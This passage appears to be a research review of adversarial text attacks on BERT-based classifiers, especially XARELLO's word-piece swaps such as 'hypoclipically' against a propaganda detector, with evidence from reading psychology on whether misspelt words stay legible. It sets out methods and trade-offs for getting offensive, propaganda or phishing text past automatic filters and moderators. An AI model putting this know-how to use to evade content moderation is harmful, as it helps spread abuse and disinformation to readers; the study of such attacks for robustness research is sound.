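
In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed that pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) overrates words made of several pieces. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". Even if the word is surprising in its sentence, "so" is easy to guess when "uven" and "ir" are visible. Suppose that "souvenir" has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at some point in a text, but each of its pieces is 90% predictable from the other two. The word's PLL then corresponds to a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

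The effect was large enough to distort results for whole sentences. Kauf and Ivanova used simple sentences of five to seven words, such as "The traveler lost the souvenir", in which BERT split about a fifth of the words. Longer texts should be less probable, but under the original measure sentences with more tokens tended to score as more probable. The distortion disappeared when the researchers also blanked out the later pieces of the same word.

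Kauf and Ivanova tested real words, so applying their finding to non-words is an inference. BERT can predict the pieces of "souvenir" from each other because that word, unlike "vassations", appeared in its training data. But pseudo-perplexity averages over the pieces, so high probabilities for the others can offset one improbable piece. A non-word whose three pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 has a pseudo-perplexity of about 2.9, while a real word with three pieces at 0.3 each scores 3.3. Lower scores are better, so the non-word ranks higher.

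This matches BERT's training, which *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (2019) explains maximises how predictable each token is from the others, instead of the joint probability of the whole sequence. BERT-ATTACK's own calculation may be weaker still. Li and colleagues write that they feed the combinations into BERT, but do not mention blanking out any pieces. If every piece is visible, BERT's input already contains the piece it is scoring.

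### Why many of the results look like old or rare words

Every language restricts which sounds can stand next to each other (its phonotactics), and spelling has similar rules. "Vonk" is a pseudoword because it isn't an English word but could be one, unlike "dfhnxd". Psychologists make pseudowords for their experiments either by changing at least one letter of a real word or by joining common strings of two or three letters. A word-piece swap combines the two methods, because it replaces part of a real word with a common string.

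The inserted string usually obeys English spelling because the tokenizer's vocabulary consists largely of letter strings that are frequent in real text. Odd sequences therefore arise mostly where two pieces meet, and one swap creates at most two new joins. In "hypoclipically", the joins produce "cl", as in "clip", and "pi", as in "tropical". "Badn" contains an odd sequence, because English words do not end in "dn", apart from names like Haydn.

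A non-word can have plausible spelling and still be a poor imitation of an English word. "Poiseding" is easy to pronounce, but English does not add "-ing" to a form that already ends in "-ed". "Nowredibly" is also pronounceable and ends like a normal adverb, but it begins with "now", a complete word unrelated to the rest.

"Vassations" has no such flaw, because its ending "-ations" is typical of a plural noun and a noun belongs after "their lives and". People readily apply English endings to unfamiliar stems. In a 1958 experiment, Jean Berko Gleason asked children for the plural of the invented word "wug", and nearly all of them answered "wugs". An adult can probably work out in the same way that "vassations" is a plural noun, without knowing what a vassation is.

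The kind of word that gets split may also make the results look archaic. Tokenizers keep common words whole, so piece swaps mostly affect uncommon words, many of them long and of Latin or Greek origin, such as "vocations" and "hypocritically". ("Blatently" is an exception, probably split because the journalist had misspelt it.) A reader who meets "vassations" in formal prose, where an uncommon word would not be out of place, might take it for a real one. No study has tested this, and "infrequent or archaic" is the researchers' own impression.

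Przybyła and colleagues suggest that the patterns may stem from the way the victim, BERT, splits words, and from their use of fastText to describe the candidates. However, XARELLO takes its pieces from its own copy of BERT, whichever classifier it attacks, so the same non-words could also turn up in attacks on GEMMA or the BiLSTM. Analysing those examples would show whether the victim's tokenizer matters. The role of fastText is harder to judge. Its description of a string is the same wherever the string appears, so it cannot reflect whether the string completes a word at a particular place. But since the reward doesn't depend on spelling, a better description might not have changed the output.

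### When the pieces are words

In one attack on Chinese text, the pieces have meanings of their own. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and the Chinese version of BERT works with single characters. Li, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces*, instead trained a masked language model on a vocabulary of 60,000 sentence-pieces, which are mostly longer. Only 9% are single characters, while 44% have two characters and 24% have three. Most of the longer ones are phrases or names.

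The attack works much like BERT-ATTACK, with 12 candidates for each piece. For 今天 ("today"), the candidates include the synonym 今日, the longer form 今天的 ("today's") and the short form 今 ("now"). All three are meaningful units of Chinese, so the program does not have to assemble a word from fragments.

The researchers compared this attack with one that used the character-based Chinese BERT and the same settings. They took 200 texts from each of four classification tasks and asked people to rate the fluency of the altered versions from 1 to 5. The sentence-piece versions scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on every task. They were slightly less effective at fooling the classifier, reducing its accuracy on news articles to 18.5%, compared with 15.0% for the character attack. The fluency differences are small, and the paper reports no test of whether they could be due to chance.

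Swapping word pieces can change a text's meaning even when the pieces are meaningful. In one court report, the program replaced 打伤 ("injured") with 重伤 ("seriously injured"), and the classifier changed its prediction of the offence from intentional injury to drunk driving. The altered sentence contains only real words, but it contradicts the next one, in which a forensic examination finds that the injury was minor.

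## Two views of whether an ungrammatical attack counts

The propaganda detector passed the sentence containing "hypoclipically", so the attack worked by the narrowest definition. Researchers disagree about what else an attack has to achieve. The message-first view requires only that the text get past the classifier and that people still understand it. The fluency view also requires the text to read like normal writing, because otherwise the attack fails with human readers. These names are not standard, but the disagreement recurs in research on text attacks and affects which programs count as strong.

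### Getting the message through

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue for the message-first view. They consider someone who wants to get an offensive message past a site's automatic filter and still convey the offence. Neither aim requires hiding the changes to the text, because an insult still works when its target can see the altered spelling.

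Chen and colleagues give the example of a crude joke about a toaster. PWWS, a synonym-swapping program from 2019, changed it to "I was all over the bally topographic because the wassailer have breast", which consists of dictionary words but makes no sense. Their own version, modelled on real users, splits the swear word with a space and adds a few irrelevant words at the end. It is obviously altered, but anyone can read it.

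Chen and colleagues argue that researchers demand subtle changes because they confuse different purposes. Researchers use adversarial examples to expose security problems, but also to test models on varied input, explain the models' decisions and produce extra training data. Limiting the changes makes sense for training data, which should be of high quality, but an attacker doesn't have that reason to limit them.

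They therefore treat fooling the classifier, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries as the attacker's main goals. Small changes and good writing, which they measure by edit distance, perplexity and grammar errors, are secondary and can be sacrificed when the goals conflict. They concede, however, that spam and fake news get a better response when the text reads naturally.

This concession matters for XARELLO because its designers had propagandists in mind, not people posting insults. Some of Chen and colleagues' own results are consistent with it, since crude changes worked well on short abusive posts, where the message-first argument is most convincing, and badly on news. Their program ROCKET imitates amateur attackers by making simple letter changes and adding distracting words. They ran it against BERT classifiers on ten datasets, with access only to the classifiers' decisions.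 On a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, compared with 56.8% and 139 queries for BERT-ATTACK. On a dataset of satirical and genuine news, ROCKET succeeded only 4.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for BERT-ATTACK.

Chen and colleagues also object that most published attacks need the classifier's probability scores, hundreds of queries and expertise in language processing, which ordinary users lack. XARELLO has the same drawbacks, at least during training, even though its output may look like a careless typist's work.

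### Misspellings that people already write

The way people write online supports the message-first view. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted over 600,000 altered spellings that people had written themselves, such as "dirrrty", "republikan" and "demokRATs", from more than 18 million sentences in nine datasets. They suggest these variants work because they sound like the original word. A reader who sounds out "republikan" gets "republican", especially in a sentence about an American president.

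Their program, ANTHRO, finds such variants with an extended form of SOUNDEX, a system for indexing surnames by sound. SOUNDEX keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO can keep more than one initial letter, and it recognises characters that look alike. It treats two strings as variants of each other if they have the same code and a small edit distance between them.

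Le and colleagues then checked whether the misspellings that attack programs invent also occur in real comments. They generated variants of more than 3,000 offensive words and looked for them in 34 million online news comments. Only 7.1% of the variants from TextBugger, a program that imitates human typing errors, and 0.27% of those from DeepWordBug appeared there, so people who misspell words on purpose seldom do it the way these two programs do. ANTHRO's figure was 55.7%, but the comparison favours ANTHRO because it takes all its variants from human writing.

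This makes the finding a weak defence of word-piece attacks. When Le and colleagues attacked with ANTHRO, they accepted only variants with the same first two letters, the same sound code and at most one edit. None of XARELLO's better imitations would pass this filter. "Hypoclipically", "copoluded" and "vassations" all take at least two edits, "bratently" changes the second letter, and "meace" drops the "n", which changes the sound code. The filter doesn't measure whether people can read a string, so these words may still be legible. But they are unlike the playful spellings readers already know from the internet.

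Le and colleagues add a requirement, which they call stealthiness, to the message-first view. Neither software nor human examiners should recognise the text as the work of a machine. They criticise TextBugger for changes such as "garbage" to "gabrage" and "dumb" to "dub", which they say may distort the meaning and are easy for a person to spot.

### Perplexity and the number of edits

Researchers often use perplexity to check the quality of an altered text automatically, assuming that a language model will assign bad writing a low probability. But perplexity doesn't measure validity, which is whether the altered text keeps its original meaning and therefore its correct label. For example, an attack that changes "good" to "bad" in a film review produces fluent English with the opposite verdict.

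Perplexity is also an unreliable measure of correct writing. Chen and colleagues found that ROCKET broke the grammar more severely than the other attacks, yet its text had lower perplexity, which is supposed to indicate greater fluency. They suspect this is because large language models are trained on a lot of informal writing, such as tweets, that resembles ROCKET's output.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, limit the number of letter edits instead. Their program, Charmer, finds the positions in a sentence where a change affects the classifier most, tries different characters there and keeps the most damaging result, repeating this until the label flips. On sentences from film reviews, Charmer fooled BERT every time with an average of 1.47 edits, while BERT-ATTACK succeeded 69.57% of the time with an average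 of 12.19. They argue that such small changes preserve meaning more easily than swapping whole words.

A low edit distance does not guarantee that a sentence keeps its meaning. Changing one letter turns "The film is now worth seeing" into "The film is not worth seeing".

Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept losing the meaning of a single word as long as the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning. This is reasonable for a film review that expresses its opinion several times, but harder to defend in propaganda detection, where one loaded word can be the only reason for the label. If readers can't make out "hypocritically", for example, they may miss the accusation of hypocrisy.

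They also agree with the fluency view that an adversarial example should not make a reader think an attack has taken place, and they include this in their definition. They try to achieve it by changing very few letters, without requiring every word to be in the dictionary.

### Text that has to convince someone

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, note that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing all target people, so a text that gets past the detector must still work on its readers. They therefore require the text to be valid and also natural, meaning that readers think a person wrote it. They argue that a text lacking either property may still cause the classifier to make a mistake, but its effect on people is negligible. In their example, an earlier attack had replaced real names in a fake news story with invented ones such as "Donald Hobo".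 The detector no longer classified the story as fake, but they consider it useless as fake news.

Dyrmishi's blog post *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* applies the argument to phishing. The message "You have win the lottery. Click here claim your prize" is understandable and might get past many filters, but most people would hesitate to trust it. The same message in correct English is a serious threat. A phishing message has to get the reader to click, so being understandable is not enough.

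Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, had already turned similar ideas into a specification. Besides fooling the model, they require that

- people still give the text the same label,
- people judge that it has the same meaning as the original, and
- it looks natural and grammatical.

"Is BERT Really Robust?", the paper that introduced TextFooler, criticises misspelling attacks for producing unnatural sentences. TextFooler replaces whole words instead. For each important word, it collects the 50 closest synonyms, discards those that are a different part of speech, and checks that the new sentence is similar enough to the original. The part-of-speech filter is meant to preserve most of the grammar.

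*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) states the requirement even more strictly. It says adversarial text should be "lexically correct", which would rule out every non-word, however readable. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts invalid words only when the purpose is to make a model more robust.

### Four constraints and when they apply

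Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, separate the requirements that other researchers had combined. In their framework, an attack must achieve its goal, such as a changed label, while satisfying a set of constraints. They distinguish four kinds and illustrate each with a spoiled version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The last column applies the constraints to XARELLO's best-known example:

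| Constraint | Version that breaks it | "Hypoclipically" for "hypocritically" |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | Depends on whether readers recover the original word |
| Grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | Correct syntax, but not an English word |
| Overlap in characters | Sha1l i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Satisfied, with two edits |
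| No suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | Depends on whether readers notice and what they make of it |

The last Shakespeare example is correct informal English and keeps the meaning, but "gonna" is out of place in a sonnet, so a grammatical text can still arouse suspicion. Replacing a word can also keep the meaning but change the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" and the classifier's task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

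Morris and colleagues do not require all four constraints in every case. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised paper past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. But people who download an illegal PDF may know that the uploader has altered it and not care as long as the content is the same. For attacks that misspell words, Morris and colleagues drop the grammar constraint. They consider the meaning preserved if readers can correct the misspellings, and think a text with only a few may escape suspicion. Their framework can therefore allow "hypoclipically", which Jin and colleagues' requirements rule out.

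They also found that the synonym attacks often failed to meet their designers' standards. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples. For instance, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick".

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They used human judgements to set higher minimum similarities for words and sentences, and they added the grammar checker. On one set of film reviews, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. When they removed only the grammar checker, the rate rose to 11.6%, but when they removed only the minimum word similarity, it rose to 52.9%. The grammar checker therefore reduced the attack's success very little once the replacements had to be close in meaning.

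This result may not hold for word-piece attacks. TextFooler chooses among real words, and most of those that pass a strict similarity test probably fit the sentence. XARELLO relies heavily on non-words, so the dictionary penalty that Przybyła and colleagues propose could lower its score far more.

### The spell-checker argument

Supporters of the fluency view also call misspellings weak attacks because software can remove them. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of their 2023 study, arguing that people easily detect them and that spelling and grammar checkers can even reverse them. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), an earlier paper by Dyrmishi and others, treats correct grammar as essential because a grammar checker can easily detect errors. The 2019 survey makes the same point about invalid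 words and concludes that they are unlikely to harm a real system.

If a program restores "hypocritically" before the sentence reaches the classifier, the classifier receives the original word and that part of the attack fails. This argument therefore holds only if the service runs such a program and the program finds the right word. It doesn't depend on whether readers believe the text.

Ordinary users also make spelling mistakes all the time, so a service that treated each one as an attack would block a lot of innocent writing. A spell checker would flag both the journalist's "blatently" and XARELLO's "bratently", so the flag alone couldn't identify the attack.

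Researchers closer to the message-first view doubt that correction works well enough. Le and colleagues argue that checkers built around common mistakes and a maximum edit distance cannot cover the many ways people misspell words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that typo correctors work only under strict limits on what the attacker may change.

### Different attackers, different readers

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different attackers and readers. Chen and colleagues consider an ordinary user who wants to insult someone, and the reader only has to understand the insult. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider someone who spreads fake news or sends phishing emails, which readers have to believe. A misspelling that leaves an insult understandable may make a phishing email unconvincing. Dyrmishi and colleagues acknowledge that the right criteria depend on the use case, and say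 they do not mean to call existing attacks worse than claimed.

An attacker wants the target to read an insult but doesn't want a human moderator to see it. Dyrmishi points out in a blog post that visibly altered offensive language won't convince a moderator even if it fools the model. Such an insult can therefore work on its target but fail to get past a moderator. How much this matters depends on whether moderators ever look at posts the classifier has passed.

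XARELLO's imagined attacker, an organisation like the Internet Research Agency, fits the fluency view better. It has technical expertise and time to practise, and it wants to persuade the public. But persuasive writing does not have to be flawless. Morris and colleagues note that text that looks suspicious in an academic paper may look normal in a small child's homework, and a misspelling that would stand out in a newspaper could pass in a hurried social media post. The propaganda sentences in XARELLO's test, however, come from news articles, where readers probably expect more careful spelling.

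The two views also agree on more of XARELLO's output than one would expect from their disagreement over grammar, because both require the meaning to survive. "Continuing to slow and badn" fails under both views, and so does the fluent "that type of work" in place of "that type of injustice". The views differ only on cases such as "hypoclipically", where the word is misspelt but the meaning may have survived.

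The BODEGA score doesn't fully match either view. It gives small edits and preserved meaning equal weight, whereas Chen and colleagues rank small edits second. It also doesn't measure grammar or whether the text looks suspicious, both of which matter on the fluency view.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values or definitions, but much of it depends on testable facts. Legibility comes first, because both views depend on readers recovering the intended word. Przybyła and colleagues' appeal to first and last letters is a claim about legibility. If it is wrong and readers can't recover "hypocritically", the attack has in effect deleted a word, and it counts under the message-first view only if the sentence still makes its point without that word.

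It is also unclear why the classifier changes its decision. Morris and colleagues describe misspelling attacks as turning a word into one that the model doesn't recognise but that people can easily correct. If so, the classifier has lost information that the reader still has, and its new label is a mistake. But XARELLO often changes several words in a sentence. The label might change because "his comments" has replaced "vicious comments", and not because of the non-word. Or the new word pieces might by themselves shift the model towards a different label, whether or not it still recognises the rest of the word.

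The fluency view also assumes that readers will notice the error, attribute it to a machine and then distrust the message. They might instead take "hypoclipically" for an ordinary typing error, and the text would then still count as natural in Dyrmishi and colleagues' sense, because a person could have written it. Their survey found no sign that grammar errors made participants more suspicious, though it covered only attacks that replace whole words. Experience may also matter, since Le and colleagues report that people drew on what they had seen in Reddit and YouTube comments when judging whether a spelling looked natural. "Dirrrty" should therefore look more natural than "vassations".

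How easily a misspelling can be repaired depends on how much of the sentence the correcting program uses. "Meace" is one edit away from "menace", but also from "peace" and "mace". A program that compares only spellings has no basis for choosing "menace". If it chose "peace", the classifier would receive a correctly spelt sentence with a very different meaning.

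## How far first and last letters carry a misspelt word

Przybyła and colleagues rely on research into reading when they suggest that first and last letters help readers past a non-word like "hypoclipically". Psychologists broadly agree that damage to the ends of a word disrupts reading more than damage to the middle. But an attacker needs intact ends to be enough for readers to recover a word with wrong letters in the middle. That doesn't follow from the finding, because a word can still be unreadable when its first letter is intact.

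### Rawlinson's thesis and its internet version

In September 2003, a paragraph of jumbled words spread across the internet, claiming that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. Matt Davis, who studies language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research there. He learned that the demonstration went back to an unpublished thesis from Nottingham.

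For his thesis, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, Rawlinson (1976) ran about 36 small experiments on adults and children. He kept some letters of each word in place and either shuffled the others or replaced them with x's. His "2/R/2" condition kept the first two and last two letters in place and randomized the rest, so it fixed twice as many letters as the internet version requires. He also tried reversing the letters, changing the vowels, and replacing letters with ones that were easy to confuse with them, such as "d" for "b", or hard to confuse, such as "u" for "b".

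In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, Rawlinson wrote that shuffling the middle letters had "little or no effect" on skilled readers' understanding. One fast reader had noticed only four or five errors on a full page. Reviewers rejected the papers he wrote about his thesis. His later summary of the thesis gives conclusions but no reading times, so it doesn't show how much worse readers did with x's than with shuffled letters.

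Rawlinson's explanation is still relevant to word-piece attacks. He concluded that readers identify the middle letters largely without regard to their position, and that recognition works like sampling, so the brain can recognise a word if enough of the right letters are present, even in the wrong places. On this account, replacing letters should do more harm than shuffling them, because a shuffled word still contains all its letters, while "hypoclipically" has lost an "r" and a "t" and gained an "l" and a "p".

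Davis points out that the 2003 paragraph is also easier to read than its rule implies. In one of its sentences, 8 of the 15 words are unchanged, mostly short words like "the" and "be" that preserve the grammar. Many of the other words have only two neighbouring letters swapped. The jumbling tends to preserve the sound of a word ("toatl" for "total") and never turns one real word into another. The content is also easy to predict.

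When Davis applied the rule to sentences from BBC News, some became very hard to read. One contained "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet" (the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient). The rule can also leave a sentence with several solutions. "The sprehas had ponits and patles" could be about sherpas with pitons and plates, or about shapers with points and pleats. Both readings use the same letters as the scrambled words, with the first and last in place.

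### What jumbled letters cost a reader

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much jumbling slows people down. Thirty students at Durham University read 80 sentences while a camera system tracked their eyes. In the altered sentences, the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in every content word of more than four letters, which came to about 40% of all words. The swap was either inside the word, at its end or at its beginning:

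| Place of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed | Fixations per sentence | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – | 10.4 | 236 ms |
| Inside | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 | 244 ms |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 | 246 ms |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 | 259 ms |

A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot. The students made more fixations, and longer ones, when the swap was harder to deal with. They also looked back at earlier words more often, most of all when the swap was at the beginning of a word.

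The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy despite the swaps, although half said they hadn't understood a few words. So "probelm" is fairly easy to read, as the internet paragraph suggests, but even a minimal swap that leaves the first and last letters in place slows readers down. Rayner and colleagues note that the true slowdown is probably larger, because they left many words unaltered. If the delay fell entirely on the altered words, and all words normally take equally long to read, an interior swap increased the reading time for each altered word by roughly 30%.

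Other experiments rank the three places in much the same way. In 1958, Bruner and O'Dowd found that people took longest to identify a word when the swapped letters were at its beginning, and were quickest when they were in the middle. According to *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, White and colleagues reported in 2008 that readers of whole sentences coped better with "porblem" or "probelm" than with "problme", and worst with "rpoblem". In 2012, Johnson and Eisler asked people to read sentences as fast as they could, with two letters swapped in several of the words. Swapping the first two or last two letters slowed readers more than swapping letters inside the word. Johnson worked on these last two studies and the 2006 experiment, so they are not fully independent of it, but their results agree with Bruner and O'Dowd's.

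*Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* compared adults under 30 with adults over 65. Its experiments suggest that both groups tolerate swapped letters about equally well when they first process a word. When rereading, the older group may check words more strictly, especially their beginnings.

The importance of the last letter is less certain. In 2003, Jordan and colleagues blurred selected letters in continuous text. Blurring the first and last letters slowed readers more than blurring interior letters or only the first two, which suggests that the last letter matters in its own right. But according to *Assessing the Influence of Letter Position in Reading Normal and Transposed Texts*, there is "no consensus" on how much the different positions matter in connected text.

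### The study behind the XARELLO claim

The 2022 study by Huebert and Cleary that Przybyła and colleagues cite for their claim tested memory and did not involve misspelt words. Participants saw incomplete words, such as RA_ _ _ _OP, and typed the whole word if they could. Later they saw complete words, such as RAINDROP, and rated each one's familiarity from 0 to 10.

Some fragments showed the outer letters of a word, as in RA_ _ _ _OP, and others showed inner letters, as in _Q_IR_E_ for SQUIRREL. Both kinds showed four letters, including the second and second-last, so the comparison was of the first and last letters with two letters from the middle.

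Huebert and Cleary ran the experiment twice, with different words. The second time, they made sure that each fragment had only one solution, not counting some very obscure words, and that both kinds of fragment had the same number of adjacent letters.

| | 44 students, eight-letter words | 48 students, seven-letter words |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity after outer letters | 5.17 | 5.18 |
| Familiarity after inner letters | 4.72 | 4.51 |
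| Familiarity with no fragment | 4.54 | 3.92 |
| Effect size, outer against inner (Cohen's d) | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Outer fragments completed | 24% | 35% |
| Inner fragments completed | 8% | 17% |

Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call a value around 0.2 small. The outer letters therefore had a reliable but small effect on familiarity.

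The ratings after a fragment come only from words whose fragments the participants had failed to complete. Huebert and Cleary chose these words to find out whether letters leave a trace in memory even when the word itself doesn't come to mind. A person can therefore feel familiarity in this sense without having recognised the word. Similarly, a reader might find "vassations" vaguely familiar without knowing which word it replaced, and would then miss that word of the message.

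The completion rates are closer to reading. Outer letters helped much more than inner ones, which supports Przybyła and colleagues' general point. But even in the second experiment, where each fragment had essentially one solution, participants failed to complete 65% of the fragments that showed the first two and last two letters. In the first experiment, a few fragments had several solutions, such as CO_ _ _ _TS, which fits both CONTEXTS and COMFORTS.

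Unlike these fragments, a misspelt word in a news article usually keeps more than half of its letters, and the rest of the sentence helps the reader identify it. But a wrong letter may suggest a different word, while a blank shows the reader that a letter is missing. We therefore can't use the completion rates to estimate how many people would read "hypoclipically" correctly.

Huebert and Cleary also review older experiments that did test recognition. In one from 1981, people saw either the two outer or the two inner letters of a four-letter word before naming it, and they named it faster after seeing the outer letters. The XARELLO paper's citation therefore leads to evidence about reading, though little of it comes from Huebert and Cleary's own experiments.

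*Letter Matching In Word Familiarity* (Huebert, 2026), a later memory study, found that letters made a word feel more familiar even when they appeared in the wrong position and order. This fits Rawlinson's idea that a letter's identity counts even when its place is wrong.

*Integrating word-form representations with global similarity computation in recognition memory* treats the first and last letters separately. It compares models of memory with data from earlier experiments in which people studied words and then had to recognise them among new ones. In two of the datasets, people mistook a similar new word for a studied one clearly less often when the first letter differed than when an interior or last letter did. A third dataset showed the same tendency with more noise, and a fourth did not noticeably show it. A different last letter did not reduce mistakes in this way. In some of the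 data, people even mistook those words for studied ones more often than the others, which surprised the researchers. In memory experiments, at least, "exterior letters" may be too broad a term for what is mainly an advantage of the first letter.

### Why the outer letters may help

Crowding is one likely reason that first and last letters matter more than interior ones. Neighbouring letters interfere with each other, and an exterior letter has only one neighbour instead of two. Davis adds that readers can misplace an exterior letter in only one direction, so they are less likely to confuse its position with another letter's. Another possible mechanism comes from a model by Richard Shillcock and colleagues, in which the two halves of a word go to different hemispheres of the brain, and a jumbled word is easier to read if each letter stays in its own half.

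Crowding cannot fully explain the first letter's advantage. In experiments published in 2013, the first position had an advantage in strings of letters, even consonant strings that spell nothing, but not in strings of other symbols, which should also crowd each other. The researchers concluded that readers process the first letter of a string in a special way, whether or not the string is a word.

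*Disentangling the Role of Deviant Letter Position on Cognate Word Processing* describes experiments in which Catalan–Spanish bilinguals, like monolinguals, gave priority to the first letter. The results contradict Multilink, a model of bilingual reading that treats all positions alike. Other models give the first letter an advantage. The overlap model, for example, treats each letter's position as slightly blurred, so that the "d" in "student" also counts a little towards the positions next to it, but it blurs the first letter's position less.

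### Swapped letters and replaced letters

Most of the evidence so far comes from transposition, which swaps two letters of a word. Word-piece attacks usually substitute letters instead, and psychologists have long known that the two have different effects.

Priming experiments are the standard way to show that swapping a word's inner letters disguises it less than replacing them. The experimenter flashes a string of letters for about 50 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice, and then shows a real word that they must identify. People respond faster if the brain registers the string as similar to the word. "Stduent" helps them with "student" more than "stobent" does, although both have the same first two and last three letters. Perea and Lupker found in 2003 that "jugde" sped up responses to "judge", while "jupfe", with two letters replaced, did not. Ziegler and colleagues reported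 a similar difference in baboons in 2013. Animals trained to tell certain four-letter words from non-words mistook a non-word for a word more often when its two middle letters had been swapped than when both had been replaced.

These results count against older models in which each letter has its own slot. "Stduent" and "stobent" both match "student" in five of seven slots, so such a model predicts that they help readers equally.

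The SERIOL model, which Whitney described in 2001, instead uses pairs of letters that occur in order, whether or not they are adjacent. In "cart", for example, the pairs are "ca", "cr", "ct", "ar", "at" and "rt". A word of n letters has n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so "student" has 21. "Stduent" preserves 20 of them because only "ud" changes, to "du". "Stobent" replaces two letters and loses every pair that contains them, so it preserves only 10. The full model also gives some pairs more weight than others, but this count explains why swapping two letters does less damage than replacing them.

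Psychologists often use words with replaced letters as a baseline for words with swapped letters. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which readers would glimpse "monkey", "mnokey" or "mrekey" before their eyes reached the word "monkey". Researchers call swapped letters easy in such experiments because readers do better with them than with replaced letters. "Hypoclipically" has replaced letters, like "mrekey", so it belongs to the harder group.

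Priming lasts a fraction of a second, so people might still work out a word with replaced letters if they have longer to look at it. Rayner and Kaiser tested this in 1975 by replacing letters in whole sentences, and a 2006 paper by Rayner and colleagues gives the results. Some replacements looked like the original letters ("pncblem" for "problem") and some did not ("prkylem"). The next table shows reading time as a multiple of the time for normal text. The figures for swapped letters are calculated from the reading speeds in the 2006 paper.

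| Change | Inside the word | At the end | At the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Letters replaced by similar ones | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Letters replaced by dissimilar ones | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The two experiments were three decades apart and used different texts, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the gap between swapping and replacing letters is large. By these figures, replacing letters inside a word with similar-looking ones slows people more than swapping letters at the beginning, the most harmful kind of swap. Every kind of replacement also reduced comprehension, except similar-looking letters inside the word.

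When letters were replaced rather than swapped, replacements at the end of a word took readers no longer than replacements inside it. Only replacements at the beginning took longer. An attack that replaces letters may therefore gain less from sparing the last one than the swapping experiments suggest.

Rayner and colleagues conclude from the same comparison that readers depend on the particular letters in a word. If readers could guess each word from the rest of the sentence, it would hardly matter whether its letters were swapped or replaced, but it matters a great deal.

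Neither experiment matches a word-piece attack exactly. "Prkylem" has two wrong letters out of seven, while "hypoclipically" has two out of fourteen, and its new letters form a pronounceable syllable, unlike those in "prkylem". A propaganda sentence might also contain only one or two non-words, so most of it would take no longer to read than usual. The 1975 figures show that replaced letters are harder for readers than swapped ones, but they can't be used to predict how long anyone would need to read "hypoclipically".

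### "Hypoclipically" and "vassations" compared

The two best-known examples from the XARELLO paper both keep their first and last letters, so the exterior-letter argument applies equally to both. In other respects they are quite different:

| | hypocritically → hypoclipically | vocations → vassations |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 2 substitutions | 2 substitutions and 1 insertion |
| Original letters still in order | 12 of 14 | 7 of 9 |
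| Intact beginning and ending | hypoc-, -ically | v-, -ations |
| Letter pairs preserved | 66 of 91 (73%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |
| A competing word | hypothetically, 4 edits away | vacations, 2 edits away |

"Hypoclipically" is close to the best case for an attacker. It keeps the first five and last six letters of "hypocritically", and "clip" has the same vowel as the "crit" it replaces. It differs from "hypocritically" in two letters, but from "hypothetically", another adverb with a similar beginning and ending, in four. A reader who tries to make sense of "hypoclipically" has few alternatives to "hypocritically".

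"Vassations" replaced "vocations" but is closer to "vacations". Turning it into "vacations" takes two edits (change one "s" to "c" and delete the other), while turning it back into "vocations" takes three. It also preserves 28 of the 36 letter pairs in "vacations", or 78%, against 58% for "vocations". The first and last letters cannot help readers choose, because all three strings begin with "v" and end with "s". The context may not help either, since the original text mentions people's "lives and vocations", and "lives and vacations" is also a sensible phrase.

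A reader who settles on "vacations" would understand a different sentence from the one the journalist wrote and might not realise it, whereas someone who gets stuck on a word at least knows that something is missing. Asking people only whether they could read the sentence would miss such misreadings.

Two other non-words in XARELLO's output have the same problem. "Copoluded" is two edits from the original word, "colluded", but also two edits from "concluded", which has the same first and last letters and the same length as "copoluded". The first letter of "meace" gives readers a reason to prefer "menace" to "peace", but "mace" fits the exterior letters just as well. So at least three of the five non-words that keep both exterior letters have a competing word that also keeps them. Whether readers choose the competing word depends on the rest of the sentence, and a political article might well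 make "colluded" the obvious choice.

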